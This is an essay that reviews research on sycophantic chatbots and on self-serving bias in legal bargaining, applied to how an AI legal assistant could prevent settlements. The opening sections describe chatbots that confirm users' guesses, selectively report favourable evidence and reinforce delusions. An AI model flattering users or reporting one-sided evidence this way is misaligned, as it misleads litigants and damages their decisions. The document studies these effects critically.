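Suppose a claim is either strong or weak, and that 60% of precedents favour the plaintiff if it is strong and 40% if it is weak. A plaintiff who starts out 50% confident that her claim is strong moves to 60% after a favourable precedent and 40% after an unfavourable one. If she has told the assistant that the claim is strong, 60% of the precedents it gives her are favourable, so her confidence after one precedent averages 52%. If she has called it weak, the average is 48%. Across all users the average is still 50%. But if a user keeps calling her claim strong, the assistant keeps giving her favourable precedents 60% of the time. After twenty precedents, typically twelve favourable and eight unfavourable, she would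 be about 84% confident.

The cyclist calls her claim strong and the owner calls it weak. Their errors would cancel out in a survey of users, leaving the average unchanged, but in a lawsuit each error widens the expectation gap.

Batista and Griffiths tested the model with a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. They told 557 online participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, which was that all three were even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might get 8, 10, 12 from a chatbot instructed to confirm guesses, or 2, 8, 14 from one instructed to contradict them. A third version gave random even numbers, a fourth was instructed to praise the participant, and a fifth had no instructions about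 which sequences to choose.

With random sequences, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 5.9% with the ordinary chatbot and 8.4% with the confirming one. Confidence rose by 5.4 points with the ordinary chatbot and 9.5 with the confirming one, but fell by 57 points with random sequences. The ordinary chatbot therefore had much the same effect as the confirming one. Flattery seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples, since 11.8% of participants found the rule with the chatbot that praised them.

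Contradicting participants' guesses, however, raised discovery only to 14.1%, which was not significantly better than confirming them. More people also dropped out before the final confidence rating with random sequences (16.1%) than with the confirming chatbot (1.8%), so the two groups may have differed by the end. Participants had little at stake in a number puzzle. Still, the confirming chatbot had instructions to use only sequences that obeyed the rule, so it could mislead people with examples that were all correct, which closely matches the worry about one-sided legal advice.

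### Belief spirals

Most people ask more than one question about a dispute. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations of 100 rounds between a chatbot and a perfectly rational user who starts at 50% on a yes-or-no question. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief.
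2. The chatbot privately receives two new pieces of evidence, each of which points towards the truth with probability 3/5.
3. With probability π, it gives whichever response most supports her stated opinion, true or not. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random.
4. She updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common even when only one response in ten was sycophantic, and it happened in half of the conversations when every response was (π = 1). A chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less damage. Much of the harm therefore came from feedback. A small drift toward the wrong answer makes the user more likely to state that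 opinion and so to receive more support for it.

Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to report. Warning the user also helped. An informed user knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its responses but not how often it does so, and she estimates that rate, π, as she goes along. Her risk was highest at moderate levels of sycophancy, because when π was above about 0.6 she quickly noticed the pattern and stopped believing the chatbot. With both remedies in place, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot once π reached 0.2. For an informed user, a sycophant restricted to the truth was more dangerous than one that made things up, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect statistically.

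This supports the earlier concern about one-sided selections of real cases, but the model differs from a dispute in several ways. The model's chatbot never runs out of evidence, while an assistant that told the cyclist all five good points and none of the bad ones could make her at most 79% sure, unless it invented points or she counted some twice. But a party can turn down a reasonable offer while far less than 99% sure. The simulated user also sometimes voices the opposite opinion, which gives the chatbot a reason to support it, whereas a plaintiff always asks from the plaintiff's side.

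Real conversations provide some evidence of feedback. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people, most of whom had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A statistical model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the messages better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. The chatbot's earlier messages had the largest accumulated influence and made it likely to keep endorsing a delusion. The study is observational and its sample is extreme, so it can't show how an ordinary legal conversation would develop.

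### What changes the effect in a dispute

The cyclist's habits can matter as much as the assistant's. In the table, the ten considerations and the slant are unchanged, and she believes whatever she hears.

| What the cyclist does | Points heard for and against, on average | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Asks once | 4 and 2.5 | 60% |
| Leaves two bad facts out of her account | 4 and 1.5 | 66% |
| Asks twice and counts repeated points again | 8 and 5 | 69% |
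| Asks twice and counts each point once | 4.8 and 3.75 | 57% |
| Asks once, then reads the owner's full defence | 4 and 5 | 43% |
| Hears all ten points from a lawyer | 5 and 5 | 50% |

If she tells only one side of the story, even a neutral assistant can mislead her. An assistant that mentioned 80% of the points on both sides, but never learned about two of the bad facts, would still leave her estimate at about 60%. Knowing that assistants are sycophantic would not help her here, because she left out the facts herself.

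Asking again helps if the second answer raises points that the first one missed and if she recognizes the ones she has already heard. Both conditions are doubtful. The calculation assumes that the assistant selects its points afresh each time, but a real assistant may omit the same weaknesses from every answer, especially within a single conversation. She may also mistake repetition for confirmation, in which case asking twice does more harm than asking once.

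The owner's defence corrects her view only if she believes it. She has good reason to think he is exaggerating too, and an assistant that helps her answer his letter may give her reasons to dismiss each point as she reads it. A lawyer has less reason to exaggerate, but when the lawyer and the assistant disagree, she still has to decide which to trust.

### Why the slant is hard to learn

Users could learn to discount an assistant's forecasts if they regularly saw how their cases turned out. Suppose an assistant gives a 70% chance of winning in cases where the true chance is 50%. It would typically take about 35 verdicts before the results favoured "inflated" over "accurate" by 20 to 1. A litigant may see one verdict in a lifetime, perhaps two years after asking, by which time the developer has replaced the model. Most disputes that settle never produce a verdict. And a plaintiff who loses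 after being given a 70% chance learns very little from the loss, since plaintiffs given an accurate forecast of 70% still lose three times in ten.

When people can't observe outcomes, they have to judge an adviser in other ways, such as by whether it agrees with them. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) models people who never observe the truth and compare each source with their own reasoning, which they wrongly believe to be unbiased. The paper is about political news, but the same logic applies here. Suppose the cyclist's own legal judgment has a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth, and she knows that it is this weak. Even a perfect adviser's judgment would then have a correlation of only 0.1 with hers. A good lawyer, whose judgment has a correlation of 0.8 with the truth, would show a correlation of 0.08 with hers. An assistant with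 a correlation of 0.4 with the truth would show 0.04, but if it shares her bias and this adds 0.05, the total rises to 0.09 and she concludes that the assistant is the better adviser.

A small bias has this large effect because her own judgment is so poor, as is usual for people who need legal advice. Gentzkow and colleagues also found that hearing from a range of sources may not help and can even worsen disagreements, because people use the same biased standard to decide which sources to believe.

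General wariness is not enough either, because users have to know which way a source leans to discount its advice properly. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) describes an experiment by Hu in which 95% of subjects behaved as though they were not completely confident in their information. But someone who is only unsure whether a source is reliable may take an unwelcome answer as a sign that it isn't, which is a form of confirmation bias. In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants rated the sycophantic model as more capable and reliable than the non-sycophantic one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) similarly found that people discussing opinions trusted a deliberately objective chatbot about half a point less, on a five-point scale, than the default version.

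People could also check the answers, but they may be less inclined to check good news. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, modelled a company that wants its assistant to look as reliable on the user's topic as the company advertises. If users check every answer at the same rate, the company does best by exaggerating, or pushing answers away from what users already believe, because bold answers look like expertise. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the best policy is sycophantic for at least some answers, even though nobody rewards agreement.

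In this model, a sycophantic assistant reports an estimate closer to the user's prior belief than its own estimate is. If a cyclist put her chances at 70% and the assistant put them at 55%, it might tell her they were 65%. That answer would make her less optimistic, but by less than an honest answer would. Comparing her estimates before and after the advice would show an improvement, and only a comparison with honest advice would reveal the harm.

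## Bargaining experiments without AI: self-serving bias and impasse

The harm an assistant does depends partly on how optimistic the parties would have been without it. In the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer measured this optimism in a series of bargaining experiments with people who had identical evidence and no adviser. They also found ways to reduce the optimism and tested whether more pairs of bargainers then settled.

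### The accident case

The participants work in pairs. One plays a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after a collision, and the other plays the driver of the car. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, which the researchers abridged from a real Texas case, and each knows that the other has the same pages. A Texas judge also read the file and set the award at $30,560, but the participants do not know that figure while they bargain.

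Before bargaining, each participant privately writes down a best guess of the judge's award and a settlement that would seem fair to a neutral third party. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the payments in the 1995 version. The defendant started with $10, and every $10,000 in the case was worth $1, so a $40,000 settlement moved $4 from the defendant to the plaintiff. Anyone whose guess came within $5,000 of the real award earned another $1, which gave participants a small incentive to write down what they believed instead of what they hoped for.

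The pair then has 30 minutes, divided into six rounds. In each round both sides submit a sealed offer, and if the offers overlap, they settle at the midpoint. Otherwise each side pays $5,000 in legal fees and they try again. If the sixth round also fails, the judge's award takes effect, and by then each side has spent $25,000.

In this case the expectation gap is the plaintiff's guess of the award minus the defendant's. Settling in the first round instead of never saves a pair $50,000 in fees, so risk-neutral bargainers start with a settlement range if their gap is smaller than that. Each failed round reduces the possible saving by $10,000, because fees already paid can't be recovered. A pair with a gap of $35,000 could settle in either of the first two rounds, but if both hold out for those ten minutes, only $30,000 is left to save and no sum suits both.

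The design also removes most of the private information that Bebchuk's model relies on. Both sides know the same facts about the accident, although each may still be unsure how stubborn the other is.

### Larger gaps, fewer settlements

Thompson and Loewenstein had already found a similar pattern in a wage dispute. They had 21 pairs of business students bargain, one student for a union and the other for a steel company, after reading the same five-page description. If a pair failed to agree, the union went on strike, which cost both sides money. On average, the students playing the union thought a fair wage was $10.61, and those playing management thought it was $10.46. Under the rules of the game, that 15-cent difference was worth at most $750,000 to either side. Yet the average strike lasted 7.4 days, and a seven-day strike cost the two sides about $2 million between them. The more biased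 a pair's ideas of a fair wage were, the longer its strike tended to last.

*Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1993) introduced the accident case, with undergraduates and law students as participants. According to a review by McAdams (1998), plaintiffs on average guessed an award $14,527 higher than defendants did, and named a fair settlement $17,709 higher. If the errors had been random, as Priest and Klein assumed, these differences would have averaged about zero. Pairs with larger gaps were less likely to settle. Participants also remembered more of the arguments for their own side, and expected a judge to find those arguments stronger.

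The researchers varied the size of the legal costs and how they were divided between the two sides, but neither significantly affected how many pairs settled. This fits the economic theory badly, because the settlement condition implies that higher costs should make agreement easier. McAdams notes that an earlier experiment by Linda Stanley and Don Coursey, in which the colour of a chip drawn from an urn decided the trial, also found no such effect.

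Loewenstein and colleagues argue that people judge fairness by the merits of the case, ignoring legal costs, and resist settlements they consider unfair. In their data, disagreement about what was fair predicted impasse slightly better than disagreement about the award did. If they are right, the exact thresholds in the earlier examples, such as the 30 points that the cyclist and the owner could tolerate, are less reliable than they look. An assistant might also prevent a settlement without changing anyone's forecast, by agreeing that the other side's offer is an insult. That would be social sycophancy, and a study that asked users only for their chances of winning would miss it.

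### Learning one's role before or after reading

A link between gaps and impasse does not prove that one causes the other. Combative people might both guess high and bargain hard, and someone who has already decided to hold out for $60,000 might convince themselves that the judge would award it. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) addressed this problem by varying when participants learned which side they were on. Some learned their role, read the file, wrote down their two sums and then bargained. Others read the file and wrote down the sums before learning their role, which they were told just before bargaining.

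Twenty-eight percent of the pairs who knew their roles while reading failed to settle, compared with only 6% of the pairs who learned their roles afterwards. The participants were graduate students in business, law and public policy. McAdams reports that plaintiffs and defendants differed in their guesses of the award, and in their views of what was fair, only if they had known their roles while reading.

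This is much better evidence that the bias causes impasse. Temperament can't easily explain the difference, because combative people should be about equally common in both groups. The wish to win can't easily explain it either, because everyone knew their role, had money at stake and faced the same fees by the time the bargaining began. The groups differed in whether they knew their role when they studied the evidence. Autor also points out that the timing of the roles no longer seemed to matter once the analysis allowed for differences in perceptions.

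The result suggests that people become biased while they take in the evidence. Thompson and Loewenstein list three ways this could happen: people may distort the facts as they read, remember the favourable ones more easily, or give those facts more weight. People who learned their role late had just as much reason to favour themselves, but they had already read and judged the file. According to Autor, the hypothesis behind the design is that people find it easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate already made.

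That hypothesis combines two effects that the experiment does not separate. Participants who learned their role late had read the file impartially, but they had also committed to a figure on paper. Someone who has written down $30,000 as the likely award may find it awkward to demand $60,000 five minutes later as the plaintiff. Either effect would reduce impasse, but only impartial reading bears directly on how people evaluate evidence.

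After the bargaining, the researchers also asked participants to rate the importance of 16 arguments, eight for each side. Someone who had just failed to settle might have wanted to justify the failure, so the ratings are weaker evidence about what people thought while they read.

### The 2019 replication

In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Again, fewer pairs settled when participants knew their roles while reading, but the effect was substantially smaller than the original 22 percentage points.

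Hippel and Hoeppner then used a Bayesian analysis to compare how well the original result and a model with no effect fit the new data. The analysis favoured the model with no effect, yet they judged their replication successful. Both conclusions can be reasonable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a replication finds an effect of 6 points with a standard error of 6. That estimate is one standard error from zero but nearly three from the original effect of 22 points, so it fits no effect better than the original one. But it is still in the same direction as the original effect, and a true effect of 6 or 10 points would fit it at least as well as zero.

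The original figure therefore probably overstates the effect of knowing one's role, and the evidence for any effect is weaker than the 1995 result alone would suggest. Hippel and Hoeppner attribute the difference to the tightly controlled setting of the computer laboratory. If they are right, the bias might be stronger in ordinary negotiations, where people talk, argue and get annoyed, but the replication did not test this.

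Hippel and Hoeppner's study provided more evidence on the mechanism. They estimated that the effect on settlement came entirely from participants giving too much weight to the legal arguments on their own side. This estimate requires stronger assumptions than the main result, because an experiment can randomize when people learn their role but not how much weight they give each argument. Some other difference between participants could therefore have influenced both the weights and the bargaining.

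### More information can make the bias worse

If each party reads evidence selectively, more evidence may give them more to disagree about. McAdams notes that the 1995 paper draws this conclusion, while in most economic analyses better-informed parties settle more often. In a second experiment, Thompson and Loewenstein found that extra background information about the wage dispute made people's ideas of fairness more self-serving.

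The effect probably depends on the kind of information. A fact that settles a question leaves the two sides less room to differ, whereas ten pages of conflicting testimony give each side something to use. An assistant can give a litigant both kinds. If it tells the cyclist that the deadline for suing has passed, she has little to reinterpret, but if it gives her several arguments about whether the driver was careless, she may remember only the ones she likes.

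### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

If people neglect the evidence against them, making them look at it should bring their forecasts closer together. Babcock and colleagues tested this form of debiasing, or reducing a bias in judgement, in their 1997 study. They gave the accident case to 49 pairs of MBA students from the universities of Chicago and Pennsylvania. This time the students bargained for points towards their grade in a negotiation class.

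All the students learned their roles before they read the file. In 23 of the pairs, both students then received a short message explaining that people in disputes don't always think carefully about the weaknesses in their own case, so the judge's ruling often disappoints them. The message asked them to think about those weaknesses and list them. Neither the opponent nor the judge saw the list, so the students could be frank without giving anything away. The other 26 pairs went straight to the forecasts and the bargaining.

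| Result | Without the list (26 pairs) | With the list (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average rounds to settle, counting an impasse as seven | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Average legal costs per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Average expectation gap | $21,783 | $4,676 |

Listing weaknesses took a few minutes, halved the pairs' legal costs and almost eliminated impasse. Across both groups, the average gap was $6,562 for the 39 pairs that settled and $41,800 for the ten that didn't. A gap of the latter size would have left a narrow settlement range in the first round and none after that.

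Even with the list, however, opponents still disagreed with each other. The standard errors that Babcock and colleagues report imply that the gap varied from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about $29,000 with the list and $20,000 without it. The list changed the direction of the disagreement. Without it, the plaintiff nearly always predicted a higher award than the defendant, but with it, the defendant's prediction was about as likely to be the higher one. The slanted errors had become something like the random errors in Priest and Klein's model, many of which help a pair to settle.

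The list also seems to have done more than reduce the gap. Among pairs without the list, those with a larger gap negotiated for longer, as the theory predicts, but Babcock and colleagues found no such relationship among pairs with it. They suggest that the list made differences in forecasts less of an obstacle to agreement. This is plausible, since someone who has just written down four problems with their case may trust their own forecast less and be readier to compromise. The fall in impasse from 35% to 4% may therefore overstate the effect of narrowing the gap alone. However, with only 23 pairs and one impasse in the group with the list, the study could easily have missed a real relationship.

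### Why warnings fail

Babcock and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which they told participants about self-serving bias before the bargaining. These participants were just as biased as those who had not been told, and no more likely to settle. They expected their opponent to show the bias but seemed to think they were immune to it themselves.

Other research on judgement has had similar results. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, cite studies in which people who were taught about a bias, or told to be fair and objective, were no less biased afterwards. One reviewer they quote called the technique "absolutely worthless". By contrast, asking people to think of reasons they might be wrong has reduced several biases, including overconfidence in answers to general-knowledge questions.

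The message in the 1997 study included a warning and a request to list weaknesses. A warning alone had failed before, so listing weaknesses presumably accounted for most of the effect, but Babcock and colleagues did not compare the two in the same experiment.

A warning could even do harm if people apply it only to their opponents. Suppose the cyclist learns that litigants tend to be too optimistic. If she thinks this describes the owner but not herself, she has one more reason to ignore his arguments. A warning that her assistant is biased might work better, because she may find it easier to believe that a chatbot is flattering her than that she is flattering herself. These experiments did not test that kind of warning, since they involved no chatbot.

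### Students, small samples and a single case

The percentages in the 1997 study rest on only ten impasses, nine without the list and one with it. The list almost certainly helped these students settle, but a rough 95% confidence interval for the reduction in impasses is wide, running from about 10 to 50 percentage points.

All the accident-case studies also used the same file, which contains good arguments for both sides. A file with an obvious winner would give readers less room to interpret the evidence in their own favour. The results therefore apply best to close disputes, where an assistant's slant would probably also matter most.

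The students had not been in the accident. A real motorcyclist knows his side from the moment of the collision, so nobody could delay telling him his role, as Babcock and colleagues acknowledge. He also has his own memory of what happened, and he may be angry and in pain. These differences would probably strengthen the bias. Other differences could weaken it, since a real dispute lasts months instead of half an hour, and a lawyer, a spouse or letters from the insurer may change his mind.

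A dollar is not much of an incentive to forecast accurately, but larger payments may not help. Stark and Milyavsky describe an experiment by Engel and Glöckner in which students acted as prosecutors or defence counsel in a simulated criminal case and could earn 100 euros by predicting the ruling accurately. Their predictions still favoured their own side.

Another possibility is that the students were acting. Someone told to play a plaintiff may give a high figure because that is what plaintiffs do, and someone asked to list weaknesses may realise that the researcher expects a more modest forecast. Babcock and colleagues hoped to limit this by tying grades and payments to the results. These incentives should have made the bargaining fairly sincere, because students who held out just to stay in character would have lost money to fees.

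Legal training doesn't seem to remove the bias. In a study by Stark and Milyavsky, 468 students from twelve US law schools acted as counsel for one side or the other in a simulated injury case. The students were biased too, particularly those who disliked ambiguity. Listing weaknesses reduced the bias in their predictions of the judge's decision, but not in their views of a fair settlement. That is a concern if Loewenstein and colleagues were right that people refuse settlements mainly because they seem unfair.

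Qualified advisers may be harder to debias than students. *Can you trust your lawyer's call* (Jeklic, 2023) studied 166 people and found that legal advisers' bias towards their own side persisted despite debiasing interventions. Stark and Milyavsky also mention a study of practising lawyers in real cases, where asking them to list weaknesses did not reproduce the 1997 result. The list's success with MBA students may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on someone with a real claim.

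### From a partisan reader to a partisan adviser

These participants read the file selectively in their own favor, and a sycophantic assistant would do roughly the same for its user. If people who read this way are less likely to settle, people who receive an assistant's one-sided reading might be too. This is an inference, because nobody in these experiments had an adviser of any kind.

The successful experiments also reduced people's bias, either by hiding their role or by making them list weaknesses. An assistant would instead be adding arguments for people who already know which side they are on and may have thought of most of those arguments themselves. If the motorcyclist has already persuaded himself that the driver was careless, three more paragraphs saying so may change little. Brenner and colleagues found that one-sided arguments shift forecasts, but their students had no side and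 did not bargain.

In the 1997 study, the list reduced the average gap by about $17,000 and the impasse rate by 30 percentage points. If widening the gap has the same effect in reverse, a rough estimate is that two assistants that each moved their user's forecast by $5,000 in the user's favor would widen the gap by $10,000 and add about 18 points to the impasse rate. The real increase is probably smaller, because the list seems to have encouraged settlement in other ways too, and because Hippel and Hoeppner found a much weaker effect of role knowledge than the original experiment did.

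An assistant could also reduce a party's existing bias. Suppose a motorcyclist reading alone notices 90% of the points in his favour and 30% of those against him. An assistant that mentions 80% and 50% is slanted, but it would tell him about some weaknesses he had missed. If he took them seriously, he might settle sooner than he would have alone, though later than he would after honest advice.

It may also matter when people consult an assistant. In the 1995 experiment, participants who had formed a view of the case before they had a side to defend bargained more successfully. Litigants can't do quite that, but some will read the documents and consider the other side's position before opening a chatbot. Others will upload the whole file unread and ask whether they have a strong case. An assistant would probably influence this second group more, because they would see its selection of the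 evidence first.

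## Field studies of negotiators, lawyers and litigants

The students in the accident case had a few dollars or part of a course grade at stake, and their dispute was over in half an hour. People who negotiate for a living, or who have a real claim, might judge their prospects more realistically. Researchers have looked for self-serving bias among union leaders, school boards, trial lawyers and the parties to malpractice suits, and have mostly found signs of it. But roles in real disputes aren't assigned at random, and researchers usually have to infer what the parties believe from a list of towns, a stated goal, a refused offer or the sum a patient accepted. According to Landeo, field data that could isolate the effect of bias on impasse are scarce or non-existent.

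### Teachers' unions and school boards

In pay negotiations, teachers' unions and school boards both appeal to what comparable districts pay. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996), in *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, suspected that each side would choose comparisons that favored it. According to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, they wrote to all the school board presidents and heads of teachers' unions in Pennsylvania and asked for a fair list of comparable nearby towns. The board presidents consistently listed towns with low teacher salaries, and the union heads listed towns with high ones.

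The researchers then combined the lists with data on the negotiations. The more the salaries on the union's list exceeded those on the board's, the more common strikes were, as *Choosing the Wrong Pond* had predicted.

The union and the board could arrive at different averages without either getting a fact wrong. Suppose five neighbouring districts pay salaries of $40,000, $42,000, $44,000, $46,000 and $48,000. If the union names the top three and the board the bottom three, their averages differ by $4,000. An assistant that gave each side a selection of real comparisons that favoured it could produce the same two lists.

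The respondents were bargaining over their own districts, so the study is evidence that the bias is not limited to students playing a part. It is weaker evidence that biased beliefs cause strikes. A union head may have listed the towns the union was already citing in negotiations without believing they were the fairest comparisons. Bad labour relations could lead to both lopsided lists and strikes. Geography might matter too, because when neighbouring districts pay very different salaries, both sides have more comparisons to choose from and more reason for honest doubt about what a fair salary is. The experiments that varied when students learned their roles avoid these problems, so the two kinds of study are more convincing together than either is alone.

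### Lawyers' forecasts for their own cases

Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (*Insightful or Wishful*, 2010) asked lawyers in 44 US states about a case they expected to go to trial within six to twelve months. Each lawyer named a minimum goal, such as a sum of money or an acquittal, and estimated the chance of achieving at least that. The researchers later compared the goals with the results in 481 cases.

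| Lawyer's side | Number of lawyers | Average confidence | Goals met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiff | 182 | 65% | 52% |
| Civil defendant | 155 | 65% | 63% |
| Prosecution | 79 | 73% | 67% |
| Criminal defendant | 65 | 50% | 44% |
| All | 481 | 64% | 57% |

The plaintiffs' lawyers fell short by more than 13 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance in a group of that size, but the civil defence lawyers' shortfall of under three points could easily be due to chance.

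If both sides forecast well, their estimates of their own success should add up to 100%, but the two civil groups' estimates add up to 130%. Some of the excess is justified, because a settlement can satisfy both sides' minimum goals. The shares who met their goals add up to 114%, which leaves about 16 points of excess confidence. The lawyers were not each other's opponents, so this is only a rough guide to the expectation gap in a single case, but a gap of that size would be about half of the 30 points that the cyclist and the owner of the delivery firm could tolerate.

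Calibration was worst at the extremes. Lawyers who gave themselves less than a 46% chance estimated 27% on average but met their goals 48% of the time. Those 86 to 100% confident succeeded 70% of the time, according to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. Random error would produce some of this pattern even among unbiased lawyers, since the highest estimates tend to be the ones that err upwards.

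Random error in judging claims could also explain some of the shortfall among plaintiffs' lawyers. A lawyer who accepts only claims that look strong will accept many that are weaker than they look. Defence lawyers perhaps have less choice of cases, which might be why their forecasts were closer to the results. Overestimates from either wishful thinking or the choice of cases can lead a lawyer to advise holding out for too much, so the cause makes little difference to settlement.

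More experienced lawyers were no better calibrated. Those with ten years of practice or less were 65% confident and met their goals 57% of the time, while those with more than ten years were 63% confident and met theirs 55% of the time. One reason may be that lawyers do not notice when they miss their goals. In the follow-up interviews, interviewers did not remind them of the goals they had stated, and 66% said they had met them, though only 57% had. Two-thirds of those who had missed their goal were pleased with the result. These lawyers had a steady supply of outcomes to learn from, which most users of an assistant lack, and they were still not well calibrated.

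Before taking their estimates, Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also asked 212 of the lawyers why they might fail. Average confidence was 64.3% both in this group and among the other 269, and 18 lawyers declined to give any reason. These lawyers had probably been arguing their side for months, whereas the MBA students who benefited from listing weaknesses had received their side of the case minutes earlier.

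The study measures how well lawyers judge their chances of reaching a minimum goal they chose themselves, and it provides little evidence of how much money they expected. With the same view of the case, a lawyer who expects about $100,000 could set a goal of $60,000 and be 80% confident of reaching it, or set a goal of $120,000 and be 30% confident.

Lawyers and their clients also helped to decide whether they met the goal, since 59% of the cases settled and only 31% went to trial. A plaintiff's lawyer who aimed for $80,000 and settled for $60,000 after a bad deposition counts as overconfident, but may have responded sensibly to the new evidence. The lawyers were overconfident on average and most of their cases still settled, so this amount of optimism does not prevent settlement in most disputes. The sample may also overrepresent cases that ended quickly. Of the 859 lawyers who completed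 the first survey, the researchers dropped 331 because the trial was postponed beyond the end of the study.

### Rejected offers and trial results

Another approach is to ask whether people who refused an offer would have done better to accept it. *Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) examined 2,054 California cases that went to trial or arbitration after settlement talks failed. Every party had a lawyer. It counted a "decision error" whenever a party refused the other side's last offer and then did no better in the judgment.

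Plaintiffs made such an error in 61% of cases, at an average cost of $43,100. Defendants did so in only 24%, but their errors cost an average of $1.14 million. In the remaining 15% or so, the judgment fell between the two sides' positions. The pattern has been stable for decades. In three earlier Californian studies that Kiser and colleagues summarize, two by Samuel Gross and Kent Syverud and one by Jeffrey Rachlinski, plaintiffs erred in 56 to 65% of cases and defendants in 23 to 26%.

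Many trials would produce an "error" even if both sides judged their case correctly, so these errors don't show that most people who go to trial misjudge their case. Suppose that a court will award the cyclist either $100,000 or nothing, that she demands $60,000 and that the owner offers $40,000. If she wins, he would have done better to pay the $60,000, and if she loses, she would have done better to take the $40,000. Either way, one of them has made an "error", even if both knew the odds exactly. Kiser and colleagues also recorded an offer of $0 where the defendant had made none, so a plaintiff who received no offer and lost at trial counts as having made an error.

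Refusing an offer can also be a good decision that turns out badly. If the cyclist has a 40% chance of winning and a trial is worth $25,000 to her on average after her costs, she is right to refuse the owner's offer of $15,000. But she has a 60% chance of getting nothing, and her refusal would then be counted as an error.

Malpractice cases show that the error rate can be misleading. Patients made an error in 81% of these cases, compared with 61% for plaintiffs overall, but as a group they did much better, before legal costs, by refusing offers. The average judgment, counting defeats as zero, was about $235,000, while the average offer was about $31,000.

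The same is true of the whole sample, and for both sides. When the averages that Kiser and colleagues report are weighted by the number of cases, the average judgment is about $536,000, the average last offer $112,000 and the average last demand $667,000. On average, plaintiffs received more at trial than defendants had offered, and defendants paid less than plaintiffs had demanded. A few enormous awards strongly influence these averages, so the typical plaintiff did much worse than average.

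Failing to settle still cost the pairs what both sides spent on the trial. The consultancy Fulcrum (2009) points out that the error costs leave out legal fees, for which data are generally unavailable. The study therefore measures how money moved between the parties but omits the joint loss that makes an impasse wasteful.

The errors also have possible explanations other than optimism. Rachlinski attributed the pattern to attitudes to risk, with plaintiffs preferring a sure gain and defendants gambling to avoid a sure loss. Some lawyers also have aims that the arithmetic doesn't measure. The mediator Jeff Trueman writes that a number of those who made "bad" decisions by Kiser's standard would try the same cases again. But when Gross and Syverud interviewed 735 lawyers about their cases, only three mentioned a desire for vindication as a reason for going to trial.

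California's formal settlement offers provide some evidence on cost rules. A party who refuses such an offer and then does worse at trial may have to pay some of the other side's costs. When only the defendant had made a formal offer, 83% of plaintiffs made an error, compared with 61% when neither side had. This fits the theory that making the loser pay costs raises the stakes and encourages optimists to go to trial. But the gap could also arise if defendants made formal offers mainly in cases they expected to win, or if the offers led the more realistic plaintiffs to settle and leave the sample.

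### What malpractice settlements imply about beliefs

Studies that look only at trials leave out most disputes. Merlo and Tang (2019), in *Bargaining with Optimism*, included settled cases by inferring the parties' beliefs from how often they settled and for how much. They studied malpractice suits in Florida, where state law requires the parties to attend a settlement conference.

In the model, which Merlo and Tang set out in a 2016 draft, the doctor makes a single offer at the conference. The patient accepts anything at least as good as what she expects from the trial, so the doctor offers exactly that:

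settlement = patient's estimate of her chance × award × discount for the wait

The doctor is willing to pay this much only if

expectation gap × award ≤ doctor's cost of continuing to trial

This is the earlier settlement condition without the patient's legal costs and with an adjustment for the length of the wait.

The first equation is used to estimate a patient's belief about her chances from the sum she settles for. If injuries of a certain kind bring $400,000 at trial and she settles for $200,000, then, ignoring the wait, she must have put her chances at 50%. The second is used to estimate the gap between the patient's and doctor's beliefs from settlement rates. If continuing would cost the doctor $40,000, the two can settle only if the gap is 10 points or less. So if 80% of such pairs settle, that share must have had a gap of at most 10 points. Repeating this for cases with different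 awards and costs shows how gaps vary across the population.

The timing of settlements should also be informative, because optimism can delay settlement in Vasserman and Yildiz's model. But the Florida records contain no reliable measure of the wait between the conference and the trial. Merlo and Tang assume that all cases filed in the same county in the same month faced the same wait, and infer its effects from the results those cases had in common.

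They found that when the injury was more severe, patients were more optimistic, doctors were more pessimistic, and the gap between them was smaller. The average beliefs in the draft, which used 8,765 cases, imply gaps of only about 2 to 5 points. Even so, between 13% and 29% of cases failed to settle, depending on the injury and the doctor's qualifications. Small average gaps are compatible with these failure rates because gaps vary from case to case, and a small gap can prevent a settlement when the award is large compared with the cost of a trial.

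Both sides also misjudged the effect of board certification, a mark of specialist qualification. According to Rice University's *Do unrealistic expectations lead to unsettled malpractice lawsuits?* (2019), patients were more hopeful when the doctor was certified, and certified doctors were more pessimistic than others, but patients were less likely to win against certified doctors. A shared error like this shifts the settlement in the patient's favour without much widening the gap between the two sides' expectations.

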